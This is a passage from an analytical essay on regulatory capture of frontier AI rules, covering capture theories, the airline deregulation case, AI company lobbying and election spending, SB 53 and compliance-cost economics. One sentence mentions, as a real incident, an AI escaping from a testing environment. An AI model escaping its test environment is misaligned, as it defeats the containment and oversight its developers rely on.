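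The AI equivalent would be a developer and a safety group backing the same bill, as Anthropic and Encode did with SB 53. Yandle's theory suggests that the clauses each of them fought for are more informative than their joint endorsement. A developer that supports audits in general but insists on a standard copied from its own procedures looks more like a bootlegger than one that accepts a standard it doesn't yet meet.

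### Capture without bribes or bad faith

In the theories so far, somebody knowingly pursues a private gain. But two legal scholars have described ways an industry can get favourable rules from honest officials.

The first way is information capture. US agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and the law barely limits how much people may submit. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that this rewards participants who submit far more technical material than they need to make their point. The studies, letters and legal objections exhaust both agency staff and public-interest groups. The groups can't afford enough experts to read it all and eventually drop out, so the agency negotiates only with those who can still follow the discussion.

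Wagner thinks this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when the companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone. She developed the argument from the US Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution and toxic chemicals, where the issues are technical and hard to explain to donors or journalists. AI safety is just as technical, though the prospect of a catastrophe attracts attention. New York's new office looks more exposed to this than California's emergency office, because New York's can write regulations and will presumably invite comments on them.

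The second is cultural capture, in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does. According to Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, this can happen because regulators tend to trust people they see as part of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people in their social circle. In one experiment he cites, participants offered more money to players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the researchers had assigned the labels almost at random.

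Kwak applies this to US financial regulators before the crisis of 2007–2009. Many regulators expected to work in finance one day, and between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he thought was on the bureau's team. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for a bank regulator.

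Kwak admits that he can't prove that such influences decided any particular policy. Regulators also had serious economic arguments for deregulation, and people form beliefs for many reasons. His evidence comes mostly from experiments on other subjects, along with anecdotes like this one. It makes cultural capture plausible as a general tendency but does little to show that it influenced a given official.

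### Two kinds of capture and a test

Stigler's examples are mostly of entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain strict rules that keep rivals out. Firms can also seek weak rules, weak enforcement or no rules at all (weakening capture). Duties that do little for safety but are hard for newcomers to meet suggest entry-barrier capture, while missing duties, penalties too small to matter and inspections that never happen suggest weakening capture.

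Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call the second kind "corrosive" and think it is probably now much more common in the United States than the first. Modern health, safety and environmental rules often apply to many industries at once, so they are harder to use to keep out competitors, and companies mostly want them to cost less. Wei, Ezell and colleagues write in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) that commentators on AI have tended to use "capture" only for Stigler's kind, although most of the experts they interviewed were more worried about weak rules.

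A company might lobby for both light duties on its own models and strict controls on the open-weight models that compete with them.

Accusations of capture are easy to make, since almost every rule helps somebody. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, want much stronger evidence than a rule that an industry likes. Their definition of capture gives a test with three parts:

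- The accuser has to say what the public interest was, in a form that others could check.
- The rule or its enforcement has to depart from it, repeatedly or consistently.
- The industry has to have caused the departure through its own intent and action.

In 1892, Richard Olney, a lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission, because it would increasingly come to share the railways' point of view. His letter is a prediction by one observer with a stake in the outcome, although scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture. To establish capture, a historian would still need to check what the commission went on to do.

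The intent requirement excludes some of what Wagner describes, since the companies in her account may overwhelm an agency by accident. Wei and colleagues use a wider definition, close to the one adopted earlier, that requires industry influence and a bad outcome but no proof of intent. The wider definition seems more useful for designing a law, because industry influence can make a rule fail even if no company intended that. The stricter one is better for judging an accusation against a company.

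Even proven capture doesn't always justify repealing a rule. Moss and Carpenter let B be a rule's benefit, K its cost and C the loss that capture causes. In the simplest version, the rule is still worth having if

B − K − C > 0

If a rule brings benefits of $100 million and costs $40 million, capture that wastes $30 million still leaves the public $30 million better off than having no rule. Some scholars call this weak capture. If capture wastes $70 million, the public would be $10 million better off without the rule, and they call this strong capture. They suspect that strong capture is rare. The distinction matters for frontier AI laws because critics often conclude from a sign of company influence that there should be no law. But nobody can yet reliably estimate these benefits and costs for those laws.

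### The Civil Aeronautics Board

US airline regulation is probably the best-known case of entry-barrier capture, and one of the few that governments later reversed. From 1938 a federal board, soon named the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Airlines already flying received their routes automatically. Stigler reported in 1971 that the board had not let in a single new trunk line (a major long-distance airline) since its creation. The board kept new trunk lines out for about four decades, and between 1950 and 1974 it rejected or ignored all 79 applications from would-be entrants.

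The evidence in this case is strong on the first two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test. Congress had asked for sound development of air travel at reasonable fares. The board had no power over airlines that flew within a single state, so their fares gave an indication of what regulated fares could have been. In California and Texas, these airlines charged roughly half as much as regulated ones for journeys of similar length, with no obvious loss of safety.

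It is less clear that the airlines brought about the regulation. Their trade association campaigned for the 1938 law, and most large airlines later fought to keep it. But Congress also feared that fierce competition would bankrupt a young industry, and small towns wanted the unprofitable flights that the board's system helped to pay for. The airlines also failed to keep much of the money. Since they couldn't compete on fares, they competed with better meals and more frequent flights, many of them half empty, and their costs rose to match the high fares. Peltzman's model fits this better than Stigler's slogan, because other groups got a share and the industry's profits stayed well below a monopolist's.

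Yandle attributed the end of the system to rising energy prices, population shifts, new aircraft, and wide reporting of research on what these changes meant. Expensive fuel made it harder for airlines to afford flying half-empty planes. Economists had been publishing comparisons with the unregulated airlines since the 1960s, and Senate hearings in 1975 brought their findings to a large audience. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became the board's chairman in 1977, began allowing discounts and new competition. United, the largest airline, supported deregulation, while most of the others opposed it. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

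Stigler had thought it pointless to preach to regulators, since only a change in political support would alter what they did. Support did change, but Kahn and the research seem to have mattered too, and Yandle, who worked in Stigler's tradition, gave them credit. According to Moot (2004), the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk concluded that the deregulation of that period restored confidence in American government. Still, the correction took forty years, and it relied on a lucky comparison, since Californians could see what an unregulated flight cost. If every frontier AI developer falls under the same rules, there may be no similar comparison.

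### Why AI safety rules may be especially exposed

Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are unusually vulnerable to capture. R Street, a free-market think tank, uses Yandle's theory to make a similar case, based mainly on the public's fear of AI and the gap in knowledge between companies and officials.

Public fear of AI creates sincere supporters of regulation, the "Baptists" in the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory. R Street cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25% rated its benefits as high. When voters are worried, politicians take a risk by opposing anything called a safety measure, so a company can use such a measure to pass provisions it wants. The company can choose these provisions because legislators know less about AI and have to ask developers how models work. The answers can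 affect details such as who counts as a developer and who has to pay for compliance.

R Street finds that competition gives AI developers a motive to influence their rules. It reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen about 80% since 2023 and that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead. Firms under this pressure might well want the state to slow their rivals, and start-ups that don't exist yet can't lobby against such measures. Developers may also take part in rulemaking simply because they expect worse rules if they stay out.

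The argument shows that firms have an opportunity to gain control of their rules more convincingly than it shows that they have done so. Public fear would help sincere reformers as much as bootleggers, and some of it rests on real incidents, such as the escape from a testing environment that Houchin cited. The state laws also don't look like typical barriers to entry, because their revenue test exempts most potential challengers from the main duties. A licensing system that required approval before anyone trained a large model would fit R Street's description much better.

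R Street would rather leave AI to private standards, insurers and competing private overseers. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, also expects large technology companies to capture laws written for a specific technology, and prefers general law, such as liability for harm, which courts adapt case by case. Both proposals would give companies fewer special rules to capture. But having no special rules would also suit a developer that wants to weaken regulation through capture. Courts also mostly act after someone has been hurt, which is a serious drawback if the harm is catastrophic.

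### What changes when there are only a few firms

A small group of regulated companies, such as five AI developers, can more easily agree on a shared position. Stigler suggested that more concentrated industries could put more resources into campaigning for legislation, but he called this only a plausible conjecture.

The regulator also becomes more dependent on the companies' expertise. A restaurant inspector can learn the job from thousands of kitchens, and many people outside the industry know how to store meat, but few people outside the frontier developers have trained a frontier model. A regulator that wants to hire people with that experience has to recruit them from the companies it supervises, and may later lose them to the same companies. Kwak would expect cultural capture in this setting.

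Reliance on industry knowledge isn't necessarily capture. Moss and Carpenter discuss a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which a well-intentioned regulator has to rely on the industry for information and ends up with rules that favour the industry. The public may still be better off than if the government banned the activity or left it unregulated. The remedy in that case is to build independent expertise, and replacing the officials would achieve little.

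Having few firms also makes them easier to watch. A journalist can track what five companies ask of legislators and compare their public statements with the amendments they seek in private, but could not do this for 5,000. Moss and Carpenter count the media and the courts among the existing defences against capture. Powerful customers might also help. Stigler expected an occupation to have trouble getting a licensing law if it sold its services to a few large employers, because they would oppose it. Banks and software companies that buy access to frontier models have similar reasons to oppose rules that raise the price of access.

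The companies also disagree with one another in public, as they did over SB 1047. A developer that publishes its models' parameters wants different rules from one that sells access. Wagner proposes setting the strongest participants against each other, so that each has a reason to expose weak points in the others' submissions. A regulator could ask one developer to comment on another's claim that a safety test is impossible or too expensive. This works less well where all the developers want the same thing, such as lower penalties or less outside access to their models.

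## Evidence on company influence over frontier AI rules

Most of the evidence on AI companies and their regulation concerns what the companies spend, whom they meet and what they ask for. Much less of it shows that the companies changed the content of a rule.

A company has access when officials meet with it or give it a place on a drafting group. It has influence when officials take up its arguments or priorities. It has changed the outcome when a rule differs from the one officials would have written without its involvement. Capture also requires that the change leave the public worse off, so a list of meetings or donations is far from enough to prove it.

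### Interviews and news coverage

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, the EU and Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. Companies set the agenda when they steer officials towards some questions and away from others, for example by telling them that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information about the technology in nine. Only four experts named donations and gifts.

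These figures count experts' opinions about influence. The researchers showed each expert a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some of the answers, and they recruited some of the experts through their own contacts. An expert who has watched companies set the agenda can't easily tell which rules would have passed if the companies hadn't done so.

Most of the experts worried about companies using their influence to weaken regulation, but did not think companies had already captured US policy. Only three interviews covered companies using regulation against competitors, and an economist in one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

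A former congressional staff member suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because this costs them little and forces competitors to do the same. California's SB 53, passed a year and a half later, fits this description quite well, though this alone doesn't show regulatory capture.

The interviews are now a dated baseline because they took place when no rules for general-purpose AI were in force in the United States, Britain or the EU, so the experts had no enforcement to judge. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only the prevention of harm came up in nearly every interview. The first step in Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is to identify the public interest, and these experts would probably have disagreed about what that was.

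News coverage provides a larger but rougher count. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from bribery to hyping a technology, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

The researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they dealt with regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the time of three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. The researchers' collection averaged 3.2 instances per article, compared with 2.3 for Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the collection's articles but only 3% of the Reuters stories, so the choice of articles strongly affected which mechanisms appeared common.

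Two team members read each article separately. They picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which is a normal way to code text, but another team might well have settled them differently.

Many of the instances have little to do with how rules are made. Breaches and contentious readings of existing antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law were among the most frequent. Training a model on pirated books, for example, may break the law, but it does not influence lawmakers.

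Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs or whether any of the mechanisms changed a rule. Their count is not enough evidence for their advice that policymakers treat capture as an emergency. They did find that news stories about AI policy often describe companies avoiding rules or arguing for softer ones. The most common argument, found in 16 of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. This is evidence of attempted influence, and it fits weakening capture much better than entry-barrier capture.

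### Comments, evidence and technical arguments

Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that companies will overwhelm agencies with technical material. Only one expert in the 2024 interviews mentioned this, and a later study of public comments found little sign of it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information issued by ten US federal agencies. Removing short comments, duplicates and mass mailings left 2,664 comments, 709 of them from businesses.

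The researchers used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against 101 comments they had labelled by hand. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

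Commenters of every type except individuals often cited their own work. Of the 38 commenters who made 55% of these self-citations, ten were businesses, 13 were civil society organisations and nine were universities, so heavy self-citation was not limited to companies.

The study is good evidence that businesses don't cite more than everyone else, but it is only a partial test of Wagner's theory. It compares comments of equal length, so it doesn't test whether businesses write longer ones. It also excludes every attachment after the first because most were duplicates or supplementary material, but an organisation trying to overwhelm an agency with information might put it in supplementary material. A company may not need citations if officials already trust its word, which would be closer to Kwak's cultural capture.

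Anyone can send a comment, so commenting is the most equal form of access in the record. Tran and colleagues could not measure its effect, partly because many of the requests for comment have not led to a rule. The research they cite on other industries is mixed. Work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules, but in Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

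*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes two ways companies can use technical work to influence how they are regulated. The first, avoidance, is using a technique to take the company's conduct outside an existing rule. For example, a developer might replace personal data with synthetic data to escape a consent requirement. The second, change, is using a technique to help get future rules that are more favorable to the company. For example, a company might use safety tests to persuade officials that voluntary commitments are enough.

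The examples include the companies' own submissions to lawmakers and officials. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that the "nascency" of AI evaluation science was a reason not to make SB 1047 too prescriptive. OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 to concentrate on developing "nascent" evaluation practices. Google asked the EU to prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, then pointed out that this would make it hard to meet the draft AI Act's data requirements or to give authorities direct access to datasets.

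These documents show attempts to influence rules. Yew and Judge's analysis is conceptual and does not measure whether the attempts worked. They also accept that the techniques may still protect people. The argument that evaluations were immature may also have been correct, since a legislature that wrote a particular test into law in 2024 could easily have chosen one that is useless today. If companies kept making this argument after the science had matured, that would be better evidence of capture that weakens rules.

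Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for agenda-setting in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach searched the recordings for shared beliefs about AI, focusing on those based on familiar ideas of technological progress or the industry's view of the public interest. This method can show that senators and witnesses held such beliefs, but not how the senators would have legislated without them.

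### Lobbying and election money

Lobbying expenses are among the most reliable figures available because US law requires companies to report them. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

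The older technology companies still spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in that quarter, as Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reports. Figures for the first half of the year appear in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article:

| Company | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | Compared with before |
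|---|---|---|
| Google | about $6.5 million | similar |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | similar |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | nearly doubled |

A company's lobbying total covers every issue it lobbied on. For these firms, that includes data centres, chip exports and government contracts as well as safety rules. The total also doesn't show what the company asked for. Anthropic has spent money in favour of stricter rules, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. The totals are evidence of access, but by themselves they do not support either kind of capture.

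Wei and colleagues cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. An official who hears from lobbyists in that proportion will know the companies' objections to a bill much better than anyone else's.

AI companies and investors have put far more into elections than into lobbying. Much of the money goes to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest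 general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

Two rival networks dominated this spending. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. The other network, Public First, campaigns for stricter rules, and Anthropic is a major backer. Both networks support Democrats and Republicans.

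The table shows five of their contests. The figures for New York and South Carolina are from Stan, and the rest are from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
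| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |

White puts the South Carolina figure lower, at nearly $4.1 million.

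Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the defeat was not clearly a victory for light regulation. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, but the election went badly for Republicans generally. White found that crypto and AI money together was on the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races decided, but a single Ohio contest accounted for more than $64 million of that money, all from crypto.

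Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) likewise found that the groups opposed to regulation struggled to turn their spending into victories. Both are talking about election results, but the money might also buy access to politicians. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. White thinks crypto and AI groups give to near-certain winners to buy or reward their loyalty.

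Election spending can also deter politicians it doesn't target. A state legislator who saw a network spend $8.1 million against Bores may hesitate to sponsor the next frontier AI bill, and election results would not show this effect. One expert told Wei and colleagues that when Andreessen Horowitz promised political donations in 2023, many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

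If these donations do deter legislators, that would be evidence of weakening capture. Public First is harder to classify because it uses a large developer's money to support candidates who favour stricter rules, which is consistent with both entry-barrier capture and sincere concern about safety.

### When companies help to shape the text

Developers of general-purpose AI models had direct access to the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for those models. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society could comment, and the developers also had their own workshops with the experts. Three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed in July 2025.

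Birhane and colleagues, citing a 2025 article by Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, write that the drafters diluted the code at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. The Center for Data Innovation lists four categories of systemic risk from the code, which include cyberattacks and loss of control but not discrimination or violations of rights.

A change in the text is stronger evidence of influence than a count of meetings, but it doesn't show what caused the change. Some drafters may have thought the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses were a better place to deal with discrimination. The companies also disagreed about the result. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The case is consistent with weakening capture, but establishing that would require evidence of why the drafters made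 each change.

Companies also lobbied on the AI Act itself. An expert told Wei and colleagues that in 2023, senior European Commission members held 77% of their registered meetings on AI with industry. Two other experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital minister who joined the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3, its language model, was not in itself high-risk. Time magazine reported in 2023 that the European Parliament's text had dropped earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI got what it wanted on this point, but other companies had asked for the same thing.

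The cause is better documented in California. In July 2024, Anthropic asked for specific changes to SB 1047. The next month, Senator Wiener accepted several of them, publicly credited the company, and removed a proposed state agency for frontier models from the bill. Anthropic therefore changed the text of a frontier AI bill in a way that weakened enforcement. Wiener considered the changes reasonable, and sponsors ordinarily make concessions to win support. The bill was then vetoed, so no one could judge its effect on the public.

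Other companies tried to stop the bill altogether. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the industry cooperated with the government on voluntary safety testing but went all out to oppose even a bill as narrow as SB 1047. This fits weakening capture, since the companies welcomed oversight while it was voluntary and opposed making it law. But Newsom gave a different reason for the veto, and the bill had many other opponents.

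In March 2025, several of the companies also published their own proposals for federal policy, in response to a White House request for ideas on a national AI plan. OpenAI proposed that developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. Google also asked for federal preemption of state rules on frontier models, and it objected to making developers responsible for what other people do with their models. Anthropic asked for more government testing of models for national security risks and for tighter controls on chip exports.

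That July, Anthropic also proposed a transparency law. The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework and a summary of their tests, and it would be illegal to lie about following the framework. The company suggested exempting smaller developers, with cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending.

California passed a similar law, SB 53, two months later. The similarity is weak evidence that Anthropic caused the law, because SB 53 followed recommendations that Newsom's expert group had made in June. Yandle would examine details like the revenue threshold. California set it at $500 million, five times what Anthropic had suggested. That left out companies that Anthropic's figure might have caught, so if Anthropic wanted the law to burden smaller rivals, it largely failed.

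OpenAI's and Google's requests suggest capture that weakens regulation, since preemption in exchange for voluntary cooperation would replace binding duties with promises. Preemption became a central issue in Congress, but the 2026 bills paired it with compulsory duties, and none of them has become law. The companies may have helped set the agenda without getting the rule they asked for.

### The antitrust waiver

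In 2026 the companies' requests extended to antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. If three developers agreed to hold back their next models until they had better safety tests, they might break this law even with good motives. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman replied, in effect, that developers did not need to wait for a waiver to work on safety.

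On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The allegation does not prove anything about regulatory capture. Executives can reach the same opinion independently, and US courts usually require more than similar statements or behaviour before they find a conspiracy.

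In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout opposes any immunity for AI companies. The companies have also asked for an AI-only regulator and preemption of state laws, and Teachout argues that all three measures would free them from ordinary law. Immunity could be worth trillions of dollars to investors, and Teachout thinks companies can control a new regulatory regime much more easily than an old one.

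Teachout would rather strengthen liability for harm, whistleblower protections and enforcement by state attorneys general. If many people can enforce the law, others can still act against a company that has captured the federal regulator.

Teachout also says that companies can share safety information without colluding. This seems right for test results or reports of new attacks. It is less convincing for an agreement to delay a release, since that restricts competition whatever its purpose, and fear of falling behind may stop any one company from delaying alone. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which talks are legally safe without giving up the power to prosecute the rest.

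The request for a waiver shows an attempt at influence. A broad waiver could support entry-barrier capture if the largest developers used their talks to agree on standards that newcomers couldn't meet. It could also support weakening capture, because companies allowed to coordinate can jointly oppose a rule they all dislike. Both risks would be much smaller under a narrow waiver, with officials present at the talks and the minutes published.

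### Accusations from both sides

Opponents of AI regulation usually mean entry-barrier capture when they talk about capture. Vice President JD Vance suggested at a Paris summit in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

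Amodei answered a week later in a public statement, writing that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they are among its most important customers. Amodei also pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said Anthropic would have preferred a national standard to a collection of state laws.

The reply is strongest on start-ups, because SB 53's main duties don't apply to them. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, months after Wiener introduced it, so the company probably wasn't the main cause. States had also been writing many other kinds of AI bills, including the broad ones in Texas and Colorado, for reasons unrelated to frontier models.

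The point about customers is weaker, because a company can value the start-ups that buy its models and still welcome a burden on the few that might train competing ones. A company can also sincerely support a rule for good reasons and still gain an advantage from it. But Sacks offered no evidence that SB 53 or any similar law served the public badly, so the charge fails the first two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test.

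Critics of the industry also use the term "regulatory capture", but they ask for more regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, an opinion article that The New Republic labelled "Regulatory Capture", Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI either. Teachout likewise demands more law out of fear of capture. Anthropic's support for a rule leads Sacks to oppose it and Noah to want somebody else to write it.

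Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of regulatory capture serve their own interests, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm invests in AI start-ups, and its founders later became two of the largest donors to Leading the Future. An investor who would lose money from a rule may still be right that the rule protects incumbents. That claim depends on whether the rule costs smaller developers more, relative to their size, than it costs Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

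## Compliance costs and competition between developers

A safety rule can favour the largest AI developers even if none of them lobbied for it, because part of the cost of complying is the same for a small company as for a large one. Legislators can exempt small companies, as the US frontier laws mostly do, but an exemption gives companies just under the size limit a reason not to grow past it.

### How a rule can help firms that it burdens

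Suppose that to comply with a law, each developer has to employ ten specialists at $400,000 each and pay an outside auditor $1 million, for a total of $5 million a year. (These figures, like the others in this part, are hypothetical.) That is 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.05% for one with $10 billion, so the smaller company spends 20 times as large a share of its revenue on compliance. Costs that grow with the business don't create this disadvantage. If the law instead required human checks on a fixed share of a model's answers, a company with 20 times as many customers would pay roughly 20 times as much.

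Penalties can favour large companies in the same way. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the smaller company's revenue and 0.01% of the larger one's, while the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover is about the same share for both. SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). A developer that had spent $100 million on computing could have owed $10 million for a first violation.

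An exemption removes the burden on small firms but can discourage firms near the threshold from growing past it. Suppose the $5 million cost begins at $500 million in revenue, and a developer keeps 20% of its revenue as profit before that cost. Its profit would fall from almost $100 million just below the threshold to about $95 million just above it, and it would need another $25 million in revenue to make up the difference. A firm that could reach at most $510 million would earn more by staying just below the threshold. A firm that expects $600 million would cross it anyway, since its profit would be $115 million.

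A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule hurts its rivals more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) contrasted this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply to drive rivals out. Their follow-up, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987), argued that raising rivals' costs can be profitable even if no rival leaves the market.

Suppose a large developer sells 100 units of AI service at $10 each, and each unit costs it $6, for a profit of $400. A new rule raises its unit cost to $6.50 and its rivals' costs by more, and the market price goes up to $11. The developer now sells only 95 units, but its profit rises:

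95 × ($11 − $6.50) = $427.50

It gains as long as it sells at least 89 units. If the price rose only to $10.50, it would earn $380 on 95 units and would be better off without the rule. *Raising rivals' fixed costs* gives the general condition for a large firm with many small competitors to gain. The price customers will pay for the large firm's output, after the small firms have sold theirs, has to rise by more than the large firm's own average cost.

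Raising rivals' costs helps an incumbent most when those costs grow with output, because they then push up rivals' prices. The cost of writing a safety framework doesn't depend on how much a model is used, so it gives a rival little reason to charge more. A fixed cost like this helps an incumbent mainly when it makes a rival leave the market or stops one from entering.

### Evidence from privacy law

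The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It applies to companies of every size that handle the personal data of people in the EU, including makers of free phone apps. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising, video hosting and visitor statistics. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used. One week after GDPR took effect, the average number of vendors per website had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so market concentration rose by 17%. The increase came largely from Google and Facebook, which lost proportionally fewer websites than other vendors did.

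Fixed costs may not be the main explanation, because the websites chose to drop the vendors. A website that shares data with a careless vendor takes a legal risk, so it may prefer a large vendor that seems better at complying. Large vendors may also have better products.

By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to their pre-GDPR levels overall, except in advertising, where websites had 6% fewer ties to vendors and concentration was 6.3% higher. Weak enforcement may explain the rebound, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. But websites' use of vendors had been growing for years, so GDPR may have caused a lasting loss relative to that trend even though use returned to its earlier level.

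Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group because the law affected websites worldwide. They put more trust in their short-run results. They also didn't observe prices, so their study can't show whether Google and Facebook used their larger share to charge more.

The effect on phone apps seems to have been much larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%.

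Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so losing them did little harm. The new apps that were never released probably mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year or so fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. This suggests that developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so a cost that discourages unpromising projects also discourages some that would have succeeded. The researchers used a model of the market to estimate that GDPR would eventually reduce consumer surplus (what apps are worth to users beyond what they pay) by 32%.

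GDPR covered nearly all apps, so this study also compares the market before and after the law, and anything else that changed in 2018 could have affected the result. Two other findings point to GDPR as a cause. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which makes a change in Google's own policies a less likely explanation. And in a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The 32% estimate leaves out most of the value of better privacy, so it doesn't show that GDPR did more harm than good.

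### Firms that stop short of a threshold

French labour law requires a firm to set up a works council once it reaches 50 employees, to represent them, with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. The firm must also have a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan.

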